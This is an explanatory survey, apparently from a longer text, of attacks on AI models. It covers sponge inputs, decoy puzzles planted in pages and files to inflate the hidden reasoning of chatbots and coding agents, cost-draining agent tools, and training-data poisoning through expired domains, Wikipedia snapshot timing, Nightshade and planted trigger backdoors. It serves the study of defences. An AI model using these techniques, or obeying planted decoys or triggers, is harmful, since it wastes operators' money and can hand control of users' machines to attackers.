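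Denying attackers access to gradients may also protect a classifier less than expected. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who makes random changes to a file and keeps whichever works best. This attacker runs much the same search as one who computes gradients. The Boundary Attack also uses only random steps and the classifier's labels.

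The first explanation has better evidence for phishing and spam, because attackers there can change almost anything and easy tricks work. It is weaker when a picture must look normal to a person but the model must identify it as something else. Cropping and blurring don't achieve that, and the transfer attacks on chatbots do so without any practice queries.

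## Inputs that make a model slow and expensive

An attacker can also harm a service that answers every query correctly, by sending inputs that take far more computing than usual. The cost of a query to a language model depends heavily on its content. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningBomb*, approximate it as

cost ≈ κ × (input tokens + reasoning tokens + answer tokens)

where κ is the cost of processing one token. This is a simplification, because a model takes longer to produce each token as the text grows.

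Inputs with the same number of characters can contain very different numbers of tokens. *Sponge Examples* (Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of "Athazagoraphobia", which a common English vocabulary splits into four tokens. One typing mistake turns it into seven, and a string of the same length with a slash after every letter becomes 16. The length of the answer also varies, because the model keeps writing until it produces an end marker or reaches a limit. A reasoning model also writes more hidden reasoning when a problem seems to need it.

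### Sponge examples

A sponge example is an input designed to use as much energy or time as possible. Shumailov's team found them with an evolutionary search that needs only response times. The search starts with random strings, times the reply to each one, and keeps the tenth that took longest to answer. It then joins the left part of one kept string to the right part of another, changes some words at random, and times the new strings.

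The table shows increases over ordinary text of the same length, measured on the team's own graphics chips. For these tests, the search used an estimate of the operations inside the model instead of measuring the running time.

| Task | Characters | Energy, random text | Energy, sponge | Time, sponge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging grammar | 50 | 1.9× | 2.1× | 1.3× |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to | 50 | 13.5× | 26.6× | 20.6× |
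| English to French | 15 | 2.7× | 4.3× | 3.9× |
| English to German (2018 model) | 15 | 1.4× | 30.8× | 26.5× |
| English to Russian | 15 | 2.8× | 26.4× | 22.9× |

Searches guided only by time or energy also worked on an English-to-French translator. Three other translators took 1.6 to 3.3 times as long to process sponges found by querying one translator as they did to process ordinary text. Image classifiers were much harder to slow down, because they scale every picture to the same size and do nearly the same arithmetic on each. Even with access to the weights, the researchers raised the classifiers' estimated energy use by only 1% to 3%.

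The team then attacked Microsoft's Azure translator with inputs of 50 characters, using only response times. Ordinary text took about 1 millisecond on average, while the slowest sponge took 6 seconds, or 6,000 times as long. A typical sponge would have caused a smaller slowdown. Some translations ran to thousands of characters. The experiments took about 200,000 queries. Slow inputs became fast when the researchers sent them again, apparently because Azure stored its answers, so the search had to keep finding new ones. The researchers told Microsoft and worked with it to add sponge examples to MITRE's public collection of attacks on AI.

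Under today's per-token billing, an attacker who sends a sponge through an API pays for the extra work. Services also limit the length of a reply. According to *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), when an attack runs to this limit, its reported multiple depends largely on the owner's settings. If a normal reply has 25 tokens, the same attack scores 20× under a limit of 500 tokens and 200× under a limit of 5,000. The largest reported multiples therefore don't necessarily come from the best attacks.

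### A decoy in a web page

*OverThink* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that makes other people's queries expensive, so the attacker doesn't pay for them. The attacker adds a harmless puzzle, along with a reason to solve it, to a public page that a chatbot looks up to answer a user's question. The model works through the puzzle in its hidden reasoning and then answers the question as usual, so the user notices at most a delay. The chatbot reads the page while answering, so the attack doesn't depend on anyone collecting the page for training.

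Easier puzzles can make better decoys than harder ones. Three early reasoning models used about 21,000 tokens on a Sudoku but only 8,900 on problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Kumar and colleagues suspect that models reason longest when a task has many small steps they can check and redo. The team mostly used small planning problems as decoys, and had a language model write variants so they could keep the ones that caused the most reasoning.

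They tested one general-purpose decoy on nine models: OpenAI's o1, o3-mini, o4-mini and GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5, Claude 3.7, and reasoning models from xAI and Mistral. FreshQA has questions about facts that may change, SQuAD has questions about short Wikipedia passages, and MuSR has longer reasoning puzzles. The middle columns show o1's average number of reasoning tokens.

| Questions | o1, original text | o1, with decoy | Increase across the nine models |
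|---|---|---|---|
| FreshQA | 570 | 7,150 | 3× to 13× |
| SQuAD | 160 | 7,440 | 13× to 46× |
| MuSR, murder mysteries | 1,300 | 7,710 | 2× to 11× |
| MuSR, finding objects | 720 | 7,320 | 2× to 12× |
| MuSR, assigning teams | 1,180 | 7,540 | 1× to 7× |

The decoy added between 6,400 and 7,300 tokens to o1's reasoning, whatever the question was. The increase on SQuAD was 46-fold mostly because those questions normally need so little reasoning.

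Accuracy usually changed by only a few points, and the answers rarely mentioned the decoy. Exceptions included Claude 3.7, whose accuracy fell from 80% to 66% on the murder mysteries, though the sample was small enough that chance could explain part of the drop.

Newer models were not safer. Claude Fable 5 wrote about 3,900 reasoning tokens under attack, compared with 1,710 for Claude 3.7. The team also hid decoys in files that coding agents read. Reasoning rose by up to 4.3 times in OpenAI's Codex, 2.8 times in Claude Code and 12.7 times in OpenCode, an open-source agent running Kimi K2.6. The agents' programs still passed every test.

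Three commercial and open filters for malicious prompts failed to flag the decoys, which contain nothing forbidden. Using GPT-4o to remove irrelevant text from the page stopped decoys tailored to their page but roughly halved the accuracy of the answers. Against the general-purpose decoy, it left the extra reasoning in place and reduced accuracy to zero. Paraphrasing the page worked better. Reasoning fell from about six times normal to half of normal with the general-purpose decoy and was held to 1.5 times normal with the tailored one, while accuracy fell from 60% to between 40% and 50%. Kumar and colleagues call the defences largely ineffective, but in these tests paraphrasing appears to remove most of the extra reasoning while causing some wrong answers.

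### Short prompts that cause long reasoning

ReasoningBomb is for an attacker who queries the model directly. Liu and colleagues trained a language model to write short, natural-sounding puzzles that make other models reason for a long time. To speed up this training, they also trained a small network to predict the length of each reply from the internal signals of an open model. Each prediction takes about 0.2 milliseconds, whereas measuring the actual replies would have taken longer as the puzzles improved and the replies grew.

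The paper tested the puzzles on seven open models and on Claude 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 3. The reasoning models wrote an average of 19,263 reasoning tokens in response to prompts of at most 256 tokens. Replies were six to seven times as long as those to ordinary queries. The paper also reports a ratio of 287 to 1, but that compares the reply's length with that of the attacker's short prompt, not with an ordinary reply.

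In a simulation where 10% of requests were malicious and replies could not exceed 32,000 tokens, the malicious requests used 64.3% of the computing time and roughly halved the number of ordinary requests served. Each malicious request therefore took about 16 times as much computing time as an ordinary one. That is much more than the difference in length reported for the real models, so the result may not carry over to a commercial service.

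Success also depends on how the prompt reaches the model. ReasoningBomb barely increased o1's reasoning when Kumar's team tried it in their own setting. Among other methods, *ThinkTrap* searches for effective prompts by querying the target model, and *From Role Prompt to Infinite Thinking* (2026) uses personas to lengthen the reasoning of commercial and open models.

### Agents that pay for the same text again

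An agent calls a model many times during one task and often sends the whole history each time. If the first prompt has P tokens and each tool returns T tokens, then N calls use

N × P + N(N − 1)/2 × T

input tokens in total. With P and T both at 1,000, three calls use 6,000 tokens and twenty use 210,000. An attacker who controls a tool can pad its results and keep suggesting another call.

In *Persistent Billable State*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) ran 243 sessions, with and without attacks, on six families of models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. Among sessions with a listed price, attacked sessions cost 82 cents on average and $3.40 at most, while no harmless session cost more than 2.5 cents. The paper's largest multiple, 14,293, compares a session's total input with that of its first call, so any long session would have a high multiple. When attacked and harmless sessions had the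 same four turns, the most expensive attack raised the cost by only 25% to 31%, so most of the extra cost comes from prolonging the session.

*Beyond Max Tokens* (2026) reports a much larger effect. Its malicious tools raised the cost of a query by up to 658 times while the agent still completed its task, but the tests used an emulator with prepared tool replies. *Clawdrain* (2026) attacked the OpenClaw agent through an add-on and a real API. By Zhang's account, the attack made the agent use six to seven times the normal number of tokens.

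These attacks are a borderline case of public access. Anyone can publish a tool and hope that people install it, but Zhang and colleagues mainly consider an attacker who can alter a trusted service's replies, which usually requires a break-in.

### Who pays

Suppose a query normally uses 1,000 reasoning tokens and an attack raises that to 20,000, which is close to ReasoningBomb's average. The table counts only reasoning tokens, at OpenAI's November 2026 price for GPT-6.2 Astra and the prices Kumar and colleagues give for the other two models.

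| Model | Price per million output tokens | One normal query | One long query | 100,000 normal queries | 100,000 long queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | $10 | 1 cent | 20 cents | $1,000 | $20,000 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $40 | 4 cents | 80 cents | $4,000 | $80,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | $50 | 5 cents | $1 | $5,000 | $100,000 |

Under per-token billing, an attacker who sends the long queries to GPT-6.2 Astra pays the $80,000. With a decoy page, the developer whose application reads it pays, and the attacker spends almost nothing. However, the application would have to read the page 100,000 times, so the attacker needs a popular page or many pages.

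With a flat subscription, the company that offers the product bears the cost. At Astra's list price, 25 long queries would use up a $20 monthly fee. The company's actual loss would depend on its computing costs and its limits on each subscriber's use. A free service has no fee to offset the cost, and an attacker can multiply the loss by using many accounts. A service that rents its model from another company must still pay that company for every token.

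### Caps, budgets and rate limits

A hard cap on reasoning and answer tokens is the most dependable defence because it works even when an attack goes undetected. In the Astra example, a cap of 5,000 tokens would reduce the largest possible bill from $80,000 to $20,000. It would also cut off responses to honest customers with hard problems, who might pay without getting an answer. In 2020, Shumailov and colleagues proposed setting a similar cut-off by measuring ordinary inputs before launch.

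A reasoning budget can be gentler, but not every kind is binding. In their survey, Gu and colleagues distinguish limits that the software enforces from training or instructions that only encourage short reasoning. One instruction to be concise shortened replies by about 48%, but a model can ignore it. Effort settings are also only a partial defence. Under Kumar's attack, o1 wrote 10,180 reasoning tokens at high effort and 4,940 at low effort, which was still 14 times its normal amount. Kumar's team suggests estimating the budget from the user's question alone, so that a decoy in a page can't raise it.

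*Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) found that even without an attack, models often keep reasoning long after they could have given the correct answer. A reasoning budget could therefore save money on many ordinary queries, though a developer can't easily tell in advance which queries need the extra reasoning.

Limits on the number of queries do little against these attacks, because each query uses more computation. A limit on tokens per account suits the problem better, though an attacker can open several accounts. Neither limit would identify an attacker who uses a decoy page, because the expensive queries come from honest users.

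Caching whole answers protects against repeated sponge inputs but not new ones. Prompt caches would reduce the computation needed to process an agent's growing history, but the model still has to generate new reasoning each time.

For agents, Zhang and colleagues propose limits on the size of each prompt, its growth, the number of repeated calls and total spending. When applied to recordings of 41 attacks, these limits stopped all of them. Shortening old tool results also helped, and it preserved success on 10 or 11 of 12 tasks that needed the history, depending on the provider, whereas deleting the results preserved it on only 2. Of 95 public tool projects the team examined, only 17 had any of the four limits, and only one limited cost. A spending limit still lets an attacker interrupt the task by using up the budget. Checking whether the agent finished its work isn't enough either, because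 an attack can succeed even when the task does, as *Bounded Autonomy* (2026) points out.

### Large bills without this attack

There seems to be no public account of a criminal using slow inputs against a hosted model. Two large bills from 2026 look similar but had other causes. In the first case, thieves stole an API key and used $600,000 of AI credits belonging to METR, a group that evaluates AI models (Woollacott, 2026, *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys*). In the second, which was not an attack, an accounting agent at a financial company repeatedly tried to fix a corrupted record. It made more than 15,000 calls in under an hour and ran up a bill of about $50,000 (Churchill, 2026, *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, citing a report by Google Cloud and its security firm Mandiant).

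One reason no cases are known may be that slowing down a model earns an attacker nothing directly, while a stolen key provides free computing. These attacks are also hard to detect. METR took weeks to notice the theft, and a decoy that adds a few thousand hidden tokens to correct answers would be much harder to notice.

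## Publishing data that later enters a training set

Developers collect much of their training data from the public web, so anyone who publishes there has some chance of changing a future model without querying it. Doing this on purpose is called poisoning. The attacker can't choose which pages a developer collects, and may wait months for the resulting model.

The amount of data an attacker needs depends on their aim. To make a model worse at everything, they have to outweigh the good data on every subject. To spoil one concept, such as how an image generator depicts dogs, they only have to outweigh the good pictures of dogs. Planting a response to a rare phrase, called a trigger, takes the least data, probably because almost nothing else in the training set contradicts it.

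### Image links that changed owners

Most early research on poisoning assumed that the attacker could get data into the training set. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues examined whether an outsider could do this and found weaknesses in ten popular datasets.

Many image datasets contain only links and captions, because including the pictures would take up too much storage or raise copyright and privacy problems. Each user downloads the pictures from the links, and few users checked that they got the same pictures the compilers had seen. If the owner of a web domain stops paying for it, someone else can register it and serve different pictures at the old addresses.

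By buying expired domains, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of the pictures in a typical dataset for at most $60 a year. In LAION-400M, which links to 408 million pictures, 0.01% is about 41,000. Older datasets were more exposed. About 6.5% of the pictures in PubFig, from 2010, were on expired domains, compared with 0.7% for LAION-400M.

The researchers registered several expired domains and logged the requests, returning an error instead of a picture. LAION-400M alone had at least ten downloads a month. In their own copy of that dataset, they replaced 1,000 pictures (0.00025%) and left the captions unchanged. A model trained on this copy gave a chosen picture the intended wrong label 60% of the time. The researchers also looked for signs that someone had already exploited the weakness, and found only a domain reseller who had replaced pictures with an advertisement.

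### Wikipedia's timetable

Anyone can edit Wikipedia, and volunteers undo about half of all vandalism within five minutes. But developers train on complete copies of the site, which Wikipedia made on fixed dates and in a predictable order. An outsider could therefore estimate when Wikipedia would copy a given article, usually to within half an hour. A bad edit live at that moment would stay in the copy even if a volunteer removed it from the site minutes later.

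Carlini and colleagues estimated from past edits, without making any of their own, that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. The real figure would be lower, because the estimate assumes that nobody blocked the attacker or limited their edits. Of 35 other language editions, 22 were more exposed than the English one, and training sets in those languages often rely more heavily on Wikipedia.

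### Hashes and delays

The compilers of a list can protect it by publishing a cryptographic hash of each picture, a short code that changes if the file changes at all. The user's software discards any picture that doesn't match its hash. After Carlini and colleagues contacted them, the maintainers of six datasets, including LAION-400M, added such hashes. The researchers also added an option to check hashes to the most popular download tool.

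The check also discards pictures that were only resized or compressed. One dataset from 2018 had 3.3 million pictures, of which 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A looser fingerprint would keep more of the altered pictures, but an attacker could design pictures to fool it.

For Wikipedia, the researchers suggested copying articles in random order, or holding each copy back while trusted editors correct it. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of vandalism caught from 50% to 90%.

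Neither fix helps much with ordinary web pages. A hash can't detect poisoning that was already on the page when the compilers first saw it. Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages that many developers train on, has no trusted earlier version to compare with and no editors to correct it.

### Making a model worse at everything

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much corrupted training text harms a language model's predictions of clean text. The damage roughly followed

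Δ ≈ C × ε^a

where Δ is the relative increase in perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text), ε is the poisoned share of the training data, and C and a are constants fitted to the results. The exponent a determines how quickly the damage fades. If a is 2, a hundredth of the poison does a ten-thousandth of the damage. If a is 0.5, it still does a tenth.

The researchers proved that under common smoothness assumptions the exponent a should be 2, which would make small amounts of poison almost harmless. The exponents they measured were not whole numbers and changed with model size and training length, possibly because models learn much from rare examples, and learning from them also makes a model more vulnerable to rare poison. They could prove this explanation only for a much simpler model. Their experiments also used larger shares of poison than studies of planted triggers do,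 so this aim would be the hardest for an outsider to achieve.

### Spoiling one concept

An image generator may train on hundreds of millions of pictures, but only a small fraction of them show any one concept. Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) found in *Nightshade* that more than 92% of the concepts in a dataset of 600 million pictures each appeared in the captions of less than 0.04% of the pictures.

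The simplest way to spoil "dog" is to publish pictures of cats with captions about dogs. In the team's tests this took 500 to 1,000 pictures, but a filter that compared pictures with captions caught 89% of them. Nightshade instead slightly alters a real photograph of a dog to give it nearly the same embedding as a cat, as in the attacks that made chatbots describe the wrong picture:

minimise D(F(x + δ), F(x_cat))

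Here x is the photograph, δ the change, F the encoder and D the distance between its outputs. A limit on δ keeps the change hard to see. The caption still matches what a person sees, and the same filter caught only 47% of these altered photographs.

The table shows how often Stable Diffusion XL, a leading open generator at the time, drew the wrong thing after training on Nightshade pictures. The poisoning also affected related concepts, so a user couldn't avoid it by asking for a "puppy" or a "husky" instead of a "dog".

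| Concept requested | 100 poisoned pictures | 200 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target | 85% | 96% | 97% |
| Very similar | 76% | 94% | 96% |
| Similar | 69% | 79% | 88% |
| Loosely related | 22% | 36% | 55% |
| Unrelated | 5% | 5% | 6% |

These small counts come from updating a finished model with 100,000 new pictures, so 100 poisoned ones were about 0.1% of the update. When the team trained a smaller model from scratch, the number of poisoned pictures needed stayed at about 2% of the number of clean pictures of related concepts. The large generators had already been trained on an average of 986,000 such clean pictures per concept. If the same proportion holds at that scale, spoiling one concept in a large model trained from scratch would take about 20,000 poisoned pictures.

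Poisoning 250 concepts with 100 pictures each ruined Stable Diffusion XL's output for nearly everything, including untargeted concepts. But the attack used 25,000 poisoned pictures, a quarter of the number of clean pictures in a normal update.

### Artists' use of Nightshade

Shan and colleagues offered Nightshade to artists as a deterrent. A website can ask crawlers to stay away, but a developer can ignore the request, and the artist may never know. Poisoned pictures would give developers a reason to respect such requests. People downloaded Nightshade 250,000 times in its first five days. By June 2025, Nightshade and Glaze, a related tool that hides an artist's style, had together been downloaded more than 8.8 million times, according to TU Darmstadt's *Light in the darkness* (2025).

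The Nightshade team argued that the tool would work even if developers learned to detect it, because developers would then leave the pictures out of training, as the artists wanted. *LightShed*, by Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, undermined that argument by removing the poison. Their system learns what the tool's changes to pictures look like from publicly available examples. It then estimates the change in each new picture and subtracts it, as *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) explains. A developer could then train on the cleaned picture.

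The cleaning takes extra work, and a new version of Nightshade might defeat it for a time, but an artist can't update pictures that an AI developer has already downloaded. According to the University of Cambridge, the researchers behind LightShed published it partly to warn artists about these weaknesses.

### The 250-document result

In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute reported that a fixed number of documents could plant a response in language models of very different sizes (*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The poisoned documents were meant to make a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every size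 with 250.

Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker needs a fixed percentage of the training data, often 0.1%. Larger models train on more text, so that assumption made them look safer. The table compares the two, using the study's average of 1,680 tokens per poisoned document and 20 training tokens per parameter:

| Model size | Training tokens | Documents needed for 0.1% | Share taken up by 250 documents |
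|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 7,100 | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 24,000 | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 83,000 | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 155,000 | 0.00016% |

One person could hardly write 155,000 documents without automation, but could write 250. If the number of poisoned documents needed stays fixed, a larger training set also helps the attacker, because it draws on more pages where they could publish. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, and that this offsets the greater dilution of the poison in a larger training set.

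Gibberish is a mild harm, and it affects only people whose input contains the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the result doesn't prove 250 documents could teach a frontier model something complex, such as stealing data. Souly's team also left that question open, but they found that the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their percentage of the data for two other behaviours: switching from English to German, and obeying harmful requests after fine-tuning on poisoned examples.

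### Whether later training removes it

Souly's team did not put its poisoned models through chat training. An earlier study, *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), did, after poisoning 0.1% of the data. Three of the four planted behaviours survived, and one of them, producing gibberish, survived even when only 0.001% of the data was poisoned. The fourth, a trigger meant to make the model ignore its safety training, did not survive.

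Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a far more harmful behaviour in October 2026. They poisoned 0.1% of the raw training text, then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. The planted response was to download and run a program from the attacker's website. One trigger was a rare string of characters, and the other was any file path containing a certain company's name, which could appear in a victim's own request. The table shows how often at least one of 32 attempts produced the harmful command:

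| Parameters | File path | Rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Counting the best of 32 attempts makes the attack look more reliable than it is. A 92.7% success rate across 32 attempts is possible even if only about 8% of single attempts succeed. But an agent may encounter the same trigger many times, and one success could be enough to take over the machine. The largest model still occasionally produced the command when only 0.0005% of the data, about 500,000 tokens, was poisoned. This is close to the 420,000 tokens in Souly's 250 documents.

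*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite trend with size, with the smaller model keeping more of the poisoning's effect after instruction training. The attack aimed to make models favour one company over a rival, with no trigger. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, poisoning 0.1% of the data raised the preference by 19 percentage points, but only 2.6 points remained after instruction training. A model with 65 million parameters kept 7.4 of 18.6 points.

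The studies differ in ways that could explain this. Hu's documents covered 10,000 topics, while each of Graf's experiments drew on 40 questions and answers. Instruction training also gives a model a lot of practice answering ordinary questions, but none with a secret trigger. Developers therefore can't rely on later training to remove a planted response, though it may weaken a general bias.

### From a comment to a training set

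Souly's and Hu's teams put their documents directly into the training data. A real attacker has to get documents through the crawler and the developer's filters. Graf and colleagues estimated how likely comments on public web pages are to get through, using the filters from Dolma 3, an open training set. They simulated the comments instead of posting them on real sites.

| Step | Share that passes |
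|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% |
| The comment survives conversion to plain text | 71.9% |
| The page passes the filters | 5.5% |
| All three | 0.13% |

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned ones into the training set. The researchers give a range of 100,000 to a million, which they consider feasible with automated posting. Advertisements don't work because the text that crawlers save doesn't include their content.

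This estimate is probably too favourable to the attacker. Spam protection would stop some comments, and the simulated ones averaged 37.5 words, or about 50 tokens. The documents in Souly's study were more than 30 times as long, and nobody has shown that 250 short comments would have the same effect. Some developers also use a language model to rewrite web text before training. In Graf's tests, rewriting removed gibberish attacks but kept about two-thirds of false claims, so the gibberish attack in Souly's study may be one of the easier attacks to stop.

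Developers could filter comments separately from the rest of a page, or be more suspicious of text that appears between two crawls. Website owners could require people to log in before posting. These measures would also exclude useful discussions and make it harder for honest people to take part.

### Campaigns against deployed models

Some people now openly try to poison commercial models. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, January 2026) described a project that asks website owners to feed crawlers computer code full of errors. The project's organisers want to damage AI models in general, which takes far more data than planting a trigger. It was unclear whether developers would filter the code out.

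A Reddit group called r/poison, created the same month, had 46,000 followers by August. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports that such groups once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to state, falsely, that Donald Trump had died of rabies. This affected a deployed product, but it isn't clear evidence of poisoned training data, because a search summary can draw on pages retrieved at the time of the query, as in the decoy attacks on reasoning models.

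A planted trigger in a commercial model would be much harder to notice than a false news story. Hu's poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on ordinary tests, and a tester who doesn't know the trigger is unlikely to find it by accident. So the lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that nobody has succeeded.
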